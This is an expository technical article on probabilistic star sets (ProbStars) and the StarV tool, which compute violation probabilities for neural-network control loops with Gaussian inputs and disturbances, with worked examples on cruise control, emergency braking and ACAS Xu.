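# Probabilistic star sets for neural control loops with Gaussian disturbances

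## Neural control loops, reachable sets and star sets

A probabilistic star set, or ProbStar, describes the states a physical system might be in and a Gaussian probability distribution over them. Researchers in formal verification, which tries to prove that programs and machines behave as intended, use ProbStars to compute the probability that a system controlled by a neural network will reach a dangerous state. Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues introduced ProbStars in 2023 by adding probability to an older geometric representation, and have since built them into a tool called StarV.

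### The control loop

A control loop has two parts. The plant is the physical system, for instance a car, and the controller acts on it at every time step. When the plant is linear, its state moves from one step to the next by the rule

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k).

Here x(k) is the list of numbers that describes the plant at step k (positions, speeds, accelerations), u(k) is the controller's command, and the fixed matrices A and B determine how much each contributes to the next state. The controller is a neural network F that computes the command from the state, u(k) = F(x(k)). If the sensors deliver only some of the state variables, or weighted sums of them, the network uses those instead.

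Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. This makes a ReLU network piecewise linear. As long as no neuron's input changes sign, the network is a single affine map, which is a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant, and when one does, a different affine map applies.

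Adaptive cruise control is a recurring test case. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, trained a network with five layers of 20 ReLU neurons to control a car following another, with a new command every 0.1 seconds. The car in front suddenly brakes. The follower must keep a distance of at least 10 metres plus 1.4 times its speed in metres per second. It starts 59 to 62 metres behind, at 30 to 30.5 metres per second, so it initially needs at most 52.7 metres and has at least 6.3 to spare. The task is to determine whether the requirement holds for the next five seconds, or 50 steps of the loop.

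### Reachable sets

A simulation answers that question for one starting state, and there are infinitely many. Reachability analysis pushes the whole set of states through the loop at once. From an initial set X(0) it computes

X(k+1) = { A x + B F(x) : x ∈ X(k) },

and the loop is safe for K steps if none of the sets X(0), …, X(K) contains an unsafe state. Exact reachability produces these sets with nothing added. Over-approximate methods are much cheaper and produce larger sets that are certain to contain the true ones. If the larger set stays clear of danger, so does the true one. An overlap with the unsafe region settles nothing, though, because the offending states may be ones that the system never reaches, and VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability*, a page of documentation for the NNV tool, lists the verdict in that case as "unknown".

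For the cruise controller with a linear plant, NNV returned "safe" when the car in front started at 29 to 30 metres per second and "unsafe" when it started below 27.

Such verdicts show only whether a bad state is possible, which is a poor summary of a system with random inputs. A Gaussian disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error, has no largest value. In a worst-case analysis, an unlikely run of gusts can therefore nearly always push the car too close, and the verdict is "unsafe" however good the controller is. Truncating the distribution helps, but a yes-or-no answer still doesn't distinguish between events of very different likelihood. Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, gives a cruise-control case in which the two cars come too close within ten steps and then stay too close for the next five. This can happen,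 but Tran calculates that its probability is between 3.37 and 3.41 in a billion.

Two results on ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, show the same thing without a control loop. NNV and two other yes-or-no verifiers found the network unsafe in both cases. In *StarV*, the 2025 paper on the tool, Tran, Choi and colleagues put the probability of a violation at about nine in a million for one case. In the other, every input in the region under study led to a violation. An engineer would presumably treat these two networks very differently.

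Probabilistic verification computes the probability that a system is safe instead of giving a yes or no answer. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem for a single network as finding the probability that the output satisfies the safety constraints, given a probability distribution over the inputs. Its method divides the input space with regression trees and computes a guaranteed range for that probability. Random sampling is simpler and faster but gives no such guarantee, and it needs many samples when the event is rare. ProbStars instead keep the sets used in exact reachability analysis and attach a distribution to them, which is possible because of the way a star set stores its states.

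### Star sets

A star set, or star, is a triple ⟨c, V, P⟩. The centre c is a point in the state space. The columns of the matrix V are the basis vectors, and the predicate P is a condition on a vector of predicate variables α = (α₁, …, α_m). The star consists of all states

x = c + V α for which α satisfies P.

In nearly all work on neural networks, P is a list of linear constraints, Cα ≤ d, so the star is a convex polytope (a polygon in two dimensions, a polyhedron in three) or the unbounded equivalent. Any set that linear constraints can describe can be written as a star with the origin as its centre, the coordinate axes as its basis vectors, and the same constraints as P.

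Duggirala and Viswanathan (2016), in *Parsimonious, Simulation based Verification of Linear Systems*, introduced this form as the "generalized star set" and illustrated it with a car on a straight road. The state is the pair (velocity, position), and the car accelerates at a constant 2 units. Velocity and position both start between 2 and 4. As a star, this square has centre (3, 3), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a predicate that keeps α₁ and α₂ between −1 and 1. After two time units, the velocity has increased by 4 and the position by 4 plus twice the initial velocity. The table shows how this affine map changes the star. The last row adds a wall at position 15, which is not in the original example.

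| Set of states | Centre c | Basis vectors | Predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | (3, 3) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1 |
| Two time units later | (7, 13) | (1, 2), (0, 1) | unchanged |
| The part at position 15 or beyond | (7, 13) | (1, 2), (0, 1) | as before, and 2α₁ + α₂ ≥ 2 |

The second row shows that an affine map changes a star's centre and basis vectors but not its predicate P. The map x ↦ Wx + b sends c + Vα to (Wc + b) + (WV)α, so each value of α that gave a starting state now gives the state it leads to. Duggirala and Viswanathan also ran the example from a disc of starting states instead of a square, and the centre and basis vectors changed in the same way, because only P specifies the shape of the set. Since the map doesn't change α, it also leaves a probability distribution over α unchanged.

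Intersecting a star set with the half-space Hx ≤ g adds one linear constraint on α and leaves c and V unchanged. Substituting x = c + Vα into Hx ≤ g gives the new constraint, (HV)α ≤ g − Hc. For the wall, the position is 13 + 2α₁ + α₂, and requiring it to be at least 15 gives the extra constraint in the last row.

The car can hit the wall exactly when some α satisfies all the constraints in that row. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*, prove that a star is empty exactly when its predicate is, along with the other star operations. If the constraints are linear, a linear-programming solver can check whether such an α exists. Linear programming is the standard technique for maximising a linear function under linear constraints, and it also detects when no point satisfies the constraints. In the example,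 α = (1, 1) satisfies them, since 2 + 1 is at least 2. Putting that α back into the first row gives a concrete counterexample, a car that starts at position 4 with velocity 4 and ends up at position 16. If the wall were at position 17, the constraint would be 2α₁ + α₂ ≥ 4. The left side never exceeds 3, so the star would be empty, which would prove that no car from the initial square reaches the wall.

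The yes-or-no answer also leaves out how likely a collision is. In the example, the values of α that hit the wall at 15 fill one sixteenth of the square. If α₁ and α₂ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/3, the probability of hitting the wall is only about 0.25%.

Linear programs also give the range of each state variable by minimising and maximising it over the predicate. Two time units into the example, the velocity lies between 6 and 8 and the position between 10 and 16. The star is more informative than these ranges because it excludes some combinations that fit both. For example, a car at velocity 6 has α₁ = −1 and can have reached position 12 at most, so velocity 6 with position 16 lies outside the star. Tools use the ranges mainly to identify the neurons in a layer that can receive both positive and negative inputs. The verifier has to split a star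 only at those neurons, into one part for each sign, and then applies an affine map to each part.

A list of constraints on x can describe the same polytopes, and earlier verifiers for ReLU networks used this form. NNV includes such a method alongside its star-based one. Tran and colleagues report that it is slow because affine maps take a lot of computation in this form and the algorithm repeatedly converts between a polytope's faces and its corners. The method timed out on most of the ACAS Xu networks.

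### From linear systems to StarV

Stars were first used to verify linear systems without neural networks. Duggirala and Viswanathan observed that n + 1 simulations of an n-dimensional linear system, one from the centre and one for each basis vector, are enough to determine the reachable set at a given time. Simulating from every corner of the initial polytope can take exponentially many. Bak and Duggirala (2017) added external inputs, such as disturbances and sensor noise, in *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs*. Each input can take any value within a bound and may change at every time step, so each step adds predicate variables and constraints to the star. Their method still handled a system with 10,914 dimensions, about a hundred times more than existing tools could manage. The inputs had bounds but no distribution, so the result covers every permitted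 sequence of inputs without weighting them by likelihood.

In 2019, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues extended stars to neural networks in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*. They applied stars to ReLU networks layer by layer and implemented the method in NNV. On ACAS Xu, their exact algorithm ran on average 19 times faster than Reluplex, a leading verifier based on logical constraint solving. When a network was unsafe, the algorithm could return the complete set of inputs that cause the violation. Its main weakness is that splitting can turn one star into 2^N in the worst case for a network with N neurons, although they found far fewer in practice. In the same year, Tran, Cai and colleagues analyzed neural network controllers in closed loop with a linear plant in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, and verified an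 emergency braking system.

Stanley Bak's tool nnenum made the exact method faster through better engineering. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), it can verify all the ACAS Xu benchmarks in under ten minutes on a standard laptop. A Stony Brook team entered nnenum in the field's annual competition in 2024, and the team's description in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) shows that stars were still its core method.

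Tran and colleagues added probability to star sets in 2023 with the ProbStar, a star whose predicate variables follow a truncated Gaussian distribution. They presented it at HSCC, a conference on hybrid systems and control. ProbStarTL, a temporal logic for stating properties over several time steps, followed at the same conference in 2025. The StarV paper, which appeared that year at CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification, describes a Python tool that combines this line of work.

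### What StarV accepts

StarV's probabilistic analysis requires piecewise linear activation functions. These include ReLU and leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers by a fixed factor instead of replacing them with zero, as well as Satlin and Satlins, which clip their input to the range from 0 to 1 and from −1 to 1 respectively. StarV supports smooth functions such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent only for yes-or-no verification. This is because a curved function does not turn a star into a finite collection of stars, so the verifier has to enclose the true set in a larger one, and the Gaussian distribution on the original variables does not determine how probable the added states are.

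The plant must be linear, in discrete or continuous time. For linear systems without a network, Tran and colleagues report probabilistic results in up to 10,000 dimensions. Checking temporal properties of a control loop requires a feedforward network and a discrete-time linear plant.

Few vehicles are exactly linear, so a linear model is needed first. For the braking system, Tran and colleagues fitted one to data from a driving simulator. For the cruise controller, they started from a nonlinear model and deleted its friction term, which is 0.0001 times the square of the speed. At 30 metres per second that term equals 0.09, while hard braking contributes 10 to the same equation. They also tried to verify the loop with the friction term included, using over-approximate methods. The network, which had been trained using the linear model, failed for every range of starting speeds they tried,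 including 29 to 30 metres per second, where the linear version was safe.

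## The probabilistic star and how network layers transform it

In a ProbStar, the Gaussian distribution stays on the predicate variables α throughout the analysis, while the network layers change the centre, basis vectors and predicate.

### Definition

Pramanik, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Perception-based Runtime Monitoring and Verification for Human-Robot Construction Systems*, used ProbStars to compute how likely a robot on a building site is to collide with a worker. Their definition has six components: a centre c, a basis matrix V, a Gaussian distribution, a predicate Cα ≤ d, and vectors l and u of lower and upper bounds on the predicate variables. Bounds are linear constraints as well, so C and d can absorb them. A ProbStar then consists of the states

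x = c + Vα, where α ~ N(μ, Σ) and Cα ≤ d.

The notation α ~ N(μ, Σ) means that α has a Gaussian distribution with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each predicate variable, and the other entries describe how the variables vary together.

The car from the previous section, with a standard deviation of 1/3 for both predicate variables, fits this form. Dividing its basis vectors by 3 and letting two variables with standard deviation 1 run from −3 to 3 describes the same ProbStar, with the same states and probabilities. In general, one can write α = μ + Lz, where LLᵀ = Σ and the entries of z are independent standard Gaussians (mean 0, variance 1). Substituting this into the definition gives a star in z with centre c + Vμ, basis matrix VL and constraints CLz ≤ d − Cμ.

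The probability of a ProbStar, in Pramanik and colleagues' definition, is the probability that α satisfies the constraints:

p = P(Cα ≤ d), with α ~ N(μ, Σ).

The star's mass is the integral of the Gaussian density over a polytope in the space of predicate variables. If the polytope is a box and the variables are independent, the mass is a product of one-dimensional probabilities. For most other polytopes it has no simple formula, and StarV estimates it numerically.

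Pramanik and colleagues call a ProbStar empty when its mass is zero, which is a weaker condition than emptiness for an ordinary star. Suppose the wall in the car example is at position 16. After two time units the car's position is 13 + 2α₁ + α₂, which reaches 16 only at α = (1, 1). An ordinary star analysis returns that point as a counterexample. The ProbStar counts as empty because a single point has probability zero under a Gaussian distribution. This doesn't affect a risk estimate, but zero mass doesn't prove that a collision is impossible.

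### Mass and conditional probability

Descriptions of ProbStars usually say that the predicate variables have a "truncated Gaussian" distribution. The phrase can mean two things. One can keep the Gaussian density as it is inside the predicate and ignore everything outside, in which case the total probability is the input mass and falls short of 1. Or one can condition on the predicate, which rescales the density so that it integrates to 1. For an event E, such as a collision, the two numbers are related by

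conditional probability of E = (mass of the part of the star where E occurs) / (input mass).

One of Tran's slides gives the probability of a ProbStar as Pr(Cα ≤ d), without any division. Below that is a density proportional to exp(−½zᵀz) inside the constraints and zero outside, with a factor 1/l that makes it integrate to 1. The constant l equals Pr(Cα ≤ d) up to a power of 2π, so computing either one gives the other.

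StarV reports the probability mass of the violating inputs, without dividing it by the mass of the input region. The results that Tran and colleagues give for property 3 of ACAS Xu on network 1-7 show this. Every input in that region violates the property, so the conditional probability of a violation is exactly 1, but StarV reports 0.986574, which is the input mass given in the same table.

The StarV paper doesn't state where the Gaussian inputs stop, but the input mass is enough to work it out. Florida State University's *truncated normal* (2025), the output of a test program for statistical software, lists 0.99865010 as the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most 3. By symmetry, the probability of landing between −3 and 3 is 2 × 0.99865010 − 1 = 0.9973002. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, and

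0.9973002⁵ = 0.986574.

The ACAS Xu experiments almost certainly used five independent inputs, each truncated three standard deviations from its mean. Property 4 supports this. It fixes one input, the other aircraft's relative heading, at a single value, and its input mass in StarV's table is 0.989244, or 0.9973002⁴, as expected if the other four inputs vary independently. Each ACAS Xu property prescribes a range for every input, so this convention puts the mean in the middle of the range and sets the standard deviation to a sixth of its width. The violation probabilities therefore depend on a convention that was chosen to make a yes-or-no benchmark probabilistic and isn't based on anything about aircraft.

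The bounds need not be three standard deviations from the mean. Pramanik and colleagues start from the standard deviation and set the bounds *a* standard deviations either side of the mean. They choose *a* = 4.5 and note that a larger *a* makes the inputs more likely to lie within the bounds. Their robot has three random variables (two coordinates and an angle), so the input mass is about 0.99998. In one of their simulations, the probability of hitting a fixed obstacle reaches 99.9% at the sixth time step. With bounds at three standard deviations, the mass computed for a collision could not have exceeded 0.9919, even if the collision was certain.

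The shortfall also grows with the number of inputs. For 100 independent inputs, each truncated at three standard deviations, the input mass would be 0.763, so nearly a quarter of the probability would lie outside the region the verifier examines.

The right probability to use depends on why the Gaussian is truncated. If the true inputs cannot leave the region, for example because a sensor clips its reading, the rescaled distribution describes them and the conditional probability is correct. If the inputs follow an unbounded Gaussian, the mass of the unsafe part is a lower bound on the probability of a violation, because inputs outside the region may also cause violations. Adding the tail mass gives an upper bound, which assumes that all inputs outside the region cause violations. StarV reports both bounds. In the ACAS Xu case with a violation probability of about nine in a million, the mass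 is 0.00000907 and the conditional probability is 0.00000919, so dividing by the input mass changes little. The upper bound over all inputs is 0.0134, almost 1,500 times larger, and nearly all of it is tail mass.

### Affine layers

The affine part of a layer, x ↦ Wx + b, maps the centre c to Wc + b and the basis matrix V to WV, as it does for ordinary stars. Pramanik and colleagues state this rule for ProbStars, with the predicate, the distribution and the bounds on α unchanged.

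The rule is exact for probabilities as well as for sets. Each α gives one state x = c + Vα and one output y = Wx + b, and the new centre and basis matrix give the same y directly from α. For any set B of possible outputs, the values of α that put y in B are therefore the same either way, as is their Gaussian probability, so the new ProbStar gives B the correct probability. This holds for any W, including singular and non-square matrices. The rule also covers convolution, average pooling and, in a trained network, batch normalisation, because these are affine maps.

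That generality matters because network layers routinely produce outputs that have no density. Suppose a layer receives the car's starting velocity 3 + α₁ and position 3 + α₂, and computes their difference in both directions:

y₁ = α₁ − α₂ and y₂ = α₂ − α₁.

Every output lies on the line y₁ + y₂ = 0. The rank of the basis matrix has dropped from 2 to 1, so the covariance matrix of y has determinant zero. The usual formula for a Gaussian density fails because it divides by the square root of that determinant. No other density on the plane would work either, since a line has no area and any density would give it probability zero. The ProbStar is unaffected because its probabilities are computed on the original square, where the event y₁ ≥ 1 becomes the constraint α₁ − α₂ ≥ 1 and has a mass of about 0.015.

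In an ACAS Xu network this happens in the first layer, which maps five inputs to 50 values. The basis matrix has 50 rows and five columns, so the reachable values occupy at most a five-dimensional slice of a 50-dimensional space. That slice has zero volume, so the neurons' values have no ordinary density over the 50-dimensional space. A ProbStar avoids this problem by integrating over the five predicate variables in every layer.

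### ReLU layers, one neuron at a time

After the affine map comes the activation function. For a ReLU layer, the verifier goes through the neurons in turn. Write r for row i of the basis matrix V, so that the input of neuron i is

xᵢ = cᵢ + rα.

Two linear programs give the smallest and largest value of xᵢ over the predicate. If the smallest is zero or more, ReLU changes nothing and the star stays as it is. If the largest is zero or less, the neuron always outputs zero, so the verifier sets cᵢ and every entry of r to zero. Otherwise the input can have either sign, and the verifier replaces the star with two:

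- In the active branch xᵢ ≥ 0. The predicate gains the constraint −rα ≤ cᵢ, and the centre and basis matrix stay the same.
- In the inactive branch xᵢ ≤ 0. The predicate gains the constraint rα ≤ −cᵢ, and the verifier sets cᵢ and the row r to zero.

Each step is an operation already described. Adding the constraint is an intersection with a half-space, and setting a row to zero is an affine map whose matrix is the identity with the i-th diagonal entry replaced by 0. The rules Pramanik and colleagues give for both operations leave the Gaussian distribution unchanged, so a split does not alter μ or Σ. The constraint restricts which values of α are allowed, and the zero row changes the outputs they produce, but neither changes the original probability of a given value.

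At each split, ProbStars keep the original Gaussian distribution and add one row to each branch's list of constraints. Giving each branch a new Gaussian with its own mean and covariance would introduce an error at every split, because a Gaussian cut in half is no longer Gaussian. The added constraints make probabilities harder to compute later, when the verifier has to integrate the original Gaussian over a polytope with many faces.

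The order of the neurons within a layer doesn't affect the result, because zeroing one row doesn't change the others. But earlier splits can make later ones unnecessary. For example, suppose two neurons have inputs α and α + 1, where α runs from −3 to 3. Splitting on the first neuron gives a branch with α ≥ 0, where the second neuron's input is at least 1 and needs no split. The other branch splits again at α = −1, so the layer produces three stars instead of four.

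### Why the masses add up

The two branches share the boundary xᵢ = 0, because both constraints include equality. Let p be the mass of the parent star, p₊ and p₋ the masses of the active and inactive branches, and p₀ the mass of the boundary. Every α in the parent belongs to at least one branch, and only those on the boundary belong to both. Hence

p₊ + p₋ = p + p₀.

The boundary consists of the values of α for which rα = −cᵢ. Under the Gaussian distribution, rα is Gaussian with mean rμ and variance rΣrᵀ. If the variance is positive, rα equals −cᵢ with probability zero, so p₀ = 0 and the masses of the two branches add up to the parent's mass. Affine maps don't change the masses, so we can repeat the argument for each neuron in each layer to show that the masses of all the output stars add up to the input mass.

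StarV's published figures agree with this. In the property 3 case, the exact algorithm splits the input into 500 output stars, all unsafe, with a total mass of 0.986574. For property 4 on network 1-9, it produces 471 output stars, also all unsafe, with a total mass of 0.989244. Both totals match the input mass to every printed digit. A missing or double-counted star would have broken the match unless its mass was below about one in a million.

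The proof fails when rΣrᵀ = 0. If Σ is invertible, this happens only when r is all zeros, which makes the neuron's input constant on the star. If the constant is nonzero, its sign is fixed and the verifier doesn't split. If it is exactly zero, it satisfies both xᵢ ≥ 0 and xᵢ ≤ 0, so splitting would make two copies of the whole star and count its mass twice. The range test described above prevents this by splitting only when the smallest value is below zero and the largest is above it. Rounding could still cause double counting if it turned an exact zero into a range such as −10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹². Constant inputs are common in ReLU networks because every inactive branch sets a row to zero, and a neuron in the next layer may depend on that row alone.

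### The distribution of the output

The smallest example is one neuron with one input, y = ReLU(x), where x is a standard Gaussian variable truncated at −3 and 3. As a ProbStar, x has centre 0, a single basis vector equal to 1, and the constraint −3 ≤ α ≤ 3. Because x can be negative or positive, the verifier splits it at zero.

| Star | Constraints on α | Output y | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | −3 ≤ α ≤ 3 | | 0.99730 |
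| Active branch | 0 ≤ α ≤ 3 | α | 0.49865 |
| Inactive branch | −3 ≤ α ≤ 0 | 0 | 0.49865 |

Florida State University's table gives 0.99865010 for 3, so each mass is 0.99865010 − 0.5 = 0.49865010. The active branch outputs the right-hand half of the bell curve. The inactive branch has an interval of predicate variables but only one state, y = 0, so its entire mass is concentrated on that value, as a point mass. The distribution of y is therefore half point mass and half bell curve, which is neither Gaussian nor truncated Gaussian.

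The claim that ProbStars preserve the distribution through a network is therefore true of α and false of the output. For a set B of outputs, the correct statement is

mass of B = sum over all output stars j of P(α satisfies predicate j and cⱼ + Vⱼα lies in B).

Each term is a restricted piece of the same Gaussian, transformed by a different affine map. The verifier can therefore find the probability of a violation without writing down the output distribution. It intersects each output star with the unsafe region, which adds a few more constraints on α, and sums the probability masses of the intersections.

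A Gaussian approximation of that distribution would need only a mean and a variance, but it can be inaccurate even for a single neuron. In the example, conditional on the input lying within its bounds, y has mean 0.396 and standard deviation 0.575. A Gaussian with those values assigns a probability of about 25% to negative outputs, which ReLU never produces. The approximation is worse in the tail, where safety questions usually lie. The true conditional probability that y exceeds 2.5 is 0.0049, but the Gaussian gives 0.00012, about a fortieth of that. Over several layers, such errors could compound or cancel, and it would be hard to know in advance which.

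In *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) considered computing the output distribution prohibitive except in special cases, so they computed a lower bound on the probability that the output is safe. Their method starts with an ellipsoid that contains the random input with a chosen probability p, then encloses that ellipsoid's image under the network in a second ellipsoid. If the second ellipsoid lies inside the safe region, the output is safe with probability at least p. For a Gaussian input and a ReLU network, ProbStars use splitting to overcome the difficulty of computing the output distribution, though this can require a very large amount of computation.

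Output stars may overlap, but their probability masses still add because they come from different inputs. For example, a network with two neurons can compute the absolute value |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The branch with α ≥ 0 outputs α, and the branch with α ≤ 0 outputs −α. Both cover the same set of states, the interval from 0 to 3, but their masses add to 0.9973, so an analysis that merged the two stars as duplicates would lose half the probability.

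A second layer shows when the masses add up and when they don't. Suppose it computes ReLU(y − 1). On the inactive branch, y is always 0, so the new neuron's input is always −1 and the star doesn't split. The active branch splits at α = 1 into parts with masses 0.34134 and 0.15731. The three stars have a total mass of 0.99730, the same as before the second layer. If the second layer computes ReLU(y) instead, its input on the inactive branch is always 0. A verifier that split there would produce three stars of mass 0.49865 each, for a total of 1.496, which is too large to be a probability.

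### Other piecewise linear activations

The same procedure works for any activation function made of finitely many linear pieces, because the argument does not depend on the zero row. The procedure cuts the star where the pieces meet, then applies each piece's affine map to the corresponding part. Antal and colleagues developed exact star algorithms for several such functions, for bounded and unbounded input sets, but without probabilities. Adding the Gaussian distribution requires no new step, because the cuts are again half-spaces in α.

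In the negative branch of leaky ReLU, the verifier multiplies cᵢ and row r by the small slope instead of setting them to zero. Satlin needs three branches. The verifier sets cᵢ and r to zero below 0, leaves them unchanged between 0 and 1, and sets cᵢ to 1 and r to zero above 1. Satlins works the same way with limits at −1 and 1. The table shows each function applied to the input from the one-neuron example.

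| Activation | Branches | Output in each branch | Masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | α ≤ 0; α ≥ 0 | 0; α | 0.49865; 0.49865 |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.1 | α ≤ 0; α ≥ 0 | 0.1α; α | 0.49865; 0.49865 |
| Satlin | α ≤ 0; 0 ≤ α ≤ 1; α ≥ 1 | 0; α; 1 | 0.49865; 0.34134; 0.15731 |
| Satlins | α ≤ −1; −1 ≤ α ≤ 1; α ≥ 1 | −1; α; 1 | 0.15731; 0.68269; 0.15731 |

The masses depend only on where the cuts fall, so ReLU and leaky ReLU have the same masses, but the outputs differ considerably. Leaky ReLU compresses the negative half of the bell curve into the interval from −0.3 to 0 and produces no point mass, whereas Satlin and Satlins produce one at each limit. If Satlins produced the final command for a brake or a motor, 0.15731 would be the probability that the controller commands full power in one direction.

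### How many stars there can be

N ReLU neurons can produce up to 2^N stars, while N Satlin or Satlins neurons can produce up to 3^N because each has three branches. *NNV3* (2026), which describes the current version of the NNV tool, calls activations that need splitting unstable. It notes that exact reachability can become intractable for large networks because its complexity grows exponentially with the number of unstable activations. NNV's own probabilistic verification uses sampling instead of exhaustive propagation.

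The bound is far too pessimistic for networks with few inputs. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, so 2^N is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. But within one star, each neuron of the next layer divides the space of predicate variables along a hyperplane, and 50 hyperplanes can't cut a five-dimensional space into anything like 2⁵⁰ pieces. A classical result in geometry puts the maximum for n hyperplanes in m dimensions at

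C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With one variable and two neurons this gives three, as in the example with inputs α and α + 1. With five variables and 50 neurons it gives 2,369,936, compared with about 10¹⁵ for 2⁵⁰. Six layers multiply up to roughly 2 × 10³⁸ stars. That is still hopeless as a guarantee, and actual networks stay far below it. On network 1-6 with property 2, Tran and colleagues' exact analysis produced 376,352 output stars and took about 21 minutes on 16 cores.

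*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) also splits the problem by the signs of neurons' inputs, but it stops splitting early where it can. For each unfinished part, it computes linear bounds on the rest of the network and uses them to find lower and upper bounds on the part's contribution to the probability. Wang and Tsiotras prove that the method is sound and complete for feedforward ReLU networks. It relies on the same additivity, since bounds on the parts give a bound on the whole only if the parts' probabilities add up.

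The network runs again at every step of a control loop, so the exponent grows with the number of steps. The cruise controller has 100 ReLU neurons, so 50 steps could produce up to 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ stars. With a random starting state and no disturbances, the small number of predicate variables keeps the count well below that. A disturbance that adds new predicate variables at every step gradually removes this limit.

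## Closing the control loop and adding Gaussian disturbances

The verifier advances a ProbStar of states through one step of the control loop. It passes the star through the network, which may split it into several stars, and then combines each resulting star with the plant's dynamics.

### One control step

Let the state star have centre c, basis matrix V and predicate P. On branch j, the network's output is

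u = c̃ⱼ + Ṽⱼα, for α satisfying P̃ⱼ,

where P̃ⱼ contains the constraints in P and those that the splits on that branch added. Substituting x = c + Vα and this u into x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) gives

x(k+1) = (Ac + Bc̃ⱼ) + (AV + BṼⱼ)α, for α satisfying P̃ⱼ.

Each branch produces one new star, and together these stars form the reachable set at the next step. Tran and colleagues derived the rule for ordinary stars in their work on emergency braking, and the rule also applies to ProbStars because it does not change μ or Σ.

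The braking system makes a good example because its plant has only two state variables, the distance d to an obstacle and the speed v. With a time step of 1/15 of a second, the plant follows

d(k+1) = d(k) − v(k)/15 and v(k+1) = v(k) + u(k)/15,

where u is the acceleration. In one test the car starts 97 to 97.5 metres away at 25.2 to 25.5 metres per second. As a star, that is d = 97.25 + 0.25α₁ and v = 25.35 + 0.15α₂, with both predicate variables between −1 and 1.

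Suppose that on some branch the controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared and a little harder when the car is faster, so that u = −6 − 0.9α₂. (These figures are invented.) The next state is then

d = 95.56 + 0.25α₁ − 0.01α₂ and v = 24.95 + 0.09α₂.

The range of speeds has narrowed from ±0.15 to ±0.09 because the controller brakes harder at higher speeds. The verifier computes this narrowing correctly because α₂ stands for the same quantity in v and in u, so its two coefficients partly cancel.

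### Why the state and the command must share variables

Each value of α determines the state, and the state determines the command because the network is deterministic. Each α therefore leads to exactly one next state, given by the formula above. The new stars therefore contain exactly the reachable states, and any set of next states has the correct Gaussian probability. Tran and colleagues prove the claim about reachable states by induction over the steps. The argument for the probabilities is the same as for a network layer.

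The predicate P̃ⱼ matters as much as the shared variables because it selects exactly the states in the original star that lead to the commands on branch j. A verifier that combined every command with every state would pair hard braking with states in which the controller would not have braked the car.

Now suppose the verifier stored the commands as a separate set, with a variable β of its own in place of α₂. In the braking example, the speed would become 24.95 + 0.15α₂ − 0.06β, which ranges over ±0.21 instead of ±0.09. The distribution would be wrong too. If α₂ and β were independent Gaussians with standard deviation 1/3, the speed would have a standard deviation of 0.054 metres per second, when the true value is 0.03. (Both figures ignore the truncation.)

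For a single state variable and a single command, the variance of the next state is

Var(ax + bu) = a² Var(x) + b² Var(u) + 2ab Cov(x, u).

Treating x and u as independent drops the last term. In a feedback loop that term is usually negative, because feedback counteracts deviations, so dropping it makes the computed spread too large.

The error also compounds over time. For example, the plant x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) with the controller u = −x/2, which a ReLU network can compute as ½ReLU(−x) − ½ReLU(x), halves its state at every step. If the standard deviation starts at 1, it falls to about 0.001 after ten steps. If the verifier treats x and u as independent, the computed variance instead grows by a factor of 1.25 at each step and the standard deviation reaches 3.05 after ten steps, so a loop that settles quickly appears unstable.

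In Tran and colleagues' braking experiment, the controller outputs a braking force, and a second network converts that force and the current speed into an acceleration. The verifier therefore has to combine the set of forces with the set of speeds. Methods based on polyhedra or intervals cannot preserve the relationship between the two, and their reachable sets became too large to use after two steps. The star method stayed exact for all 50 steps. In the NNV paper, Tran and colleagues give the same reason for preferring stars in control loops.

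In the exact analysis, the number of stars grew over time, and the running time rose from 12 seconds for five steps to 831 seconds for 50. A faster variant enclosed all the stars in a single box after every step. It took 104 seconds for 50 steps and had almost no error for the first 45. This variant works for yes-or-no verification but can't be used to compute probabilities, because each box introduces new variables that are not tied to the original Gaussian. A ProbStar analysis has to keep the separate stars, or discard some and account for their probability mass.

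### Adding a disturbance at every step

So far, the only randomness is in the starting state. To model gusts or actuator errors, add a term to the plant:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + E w(k).

The vector w(k) contains n_w Gaussian disturbances with mean μ_w and covariance Σ_w, each truncated to an interval, and the matrix E determines how they affect the state. We assume for now that w(k) is independent of the starting state and of all earlier disturbances.

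The verifier cannot reuse α for w(k), since α describes things that have already happened. Instead, it appends n_w new predicate variables ω, one for each entry of w(k). The star on branch j then has

- centre Ac + Bc̃ⱼ, as before
- basis matrix [AV + BṼⱼ, E], which has n_w more columns
- predicate P̃ⱼ together with the lower and upper bounds on ω
- mean (μ, μ_w) and a block-diagonal covariance matrix, with Σ and Σ_w on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

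The zeros represent the independence. The result is also a ProbStar, so the next step can start the same way. Bak and Duggirala's method for linear systems already added variables for bounded inputs at each step. The new part here is the distribution on those variables.

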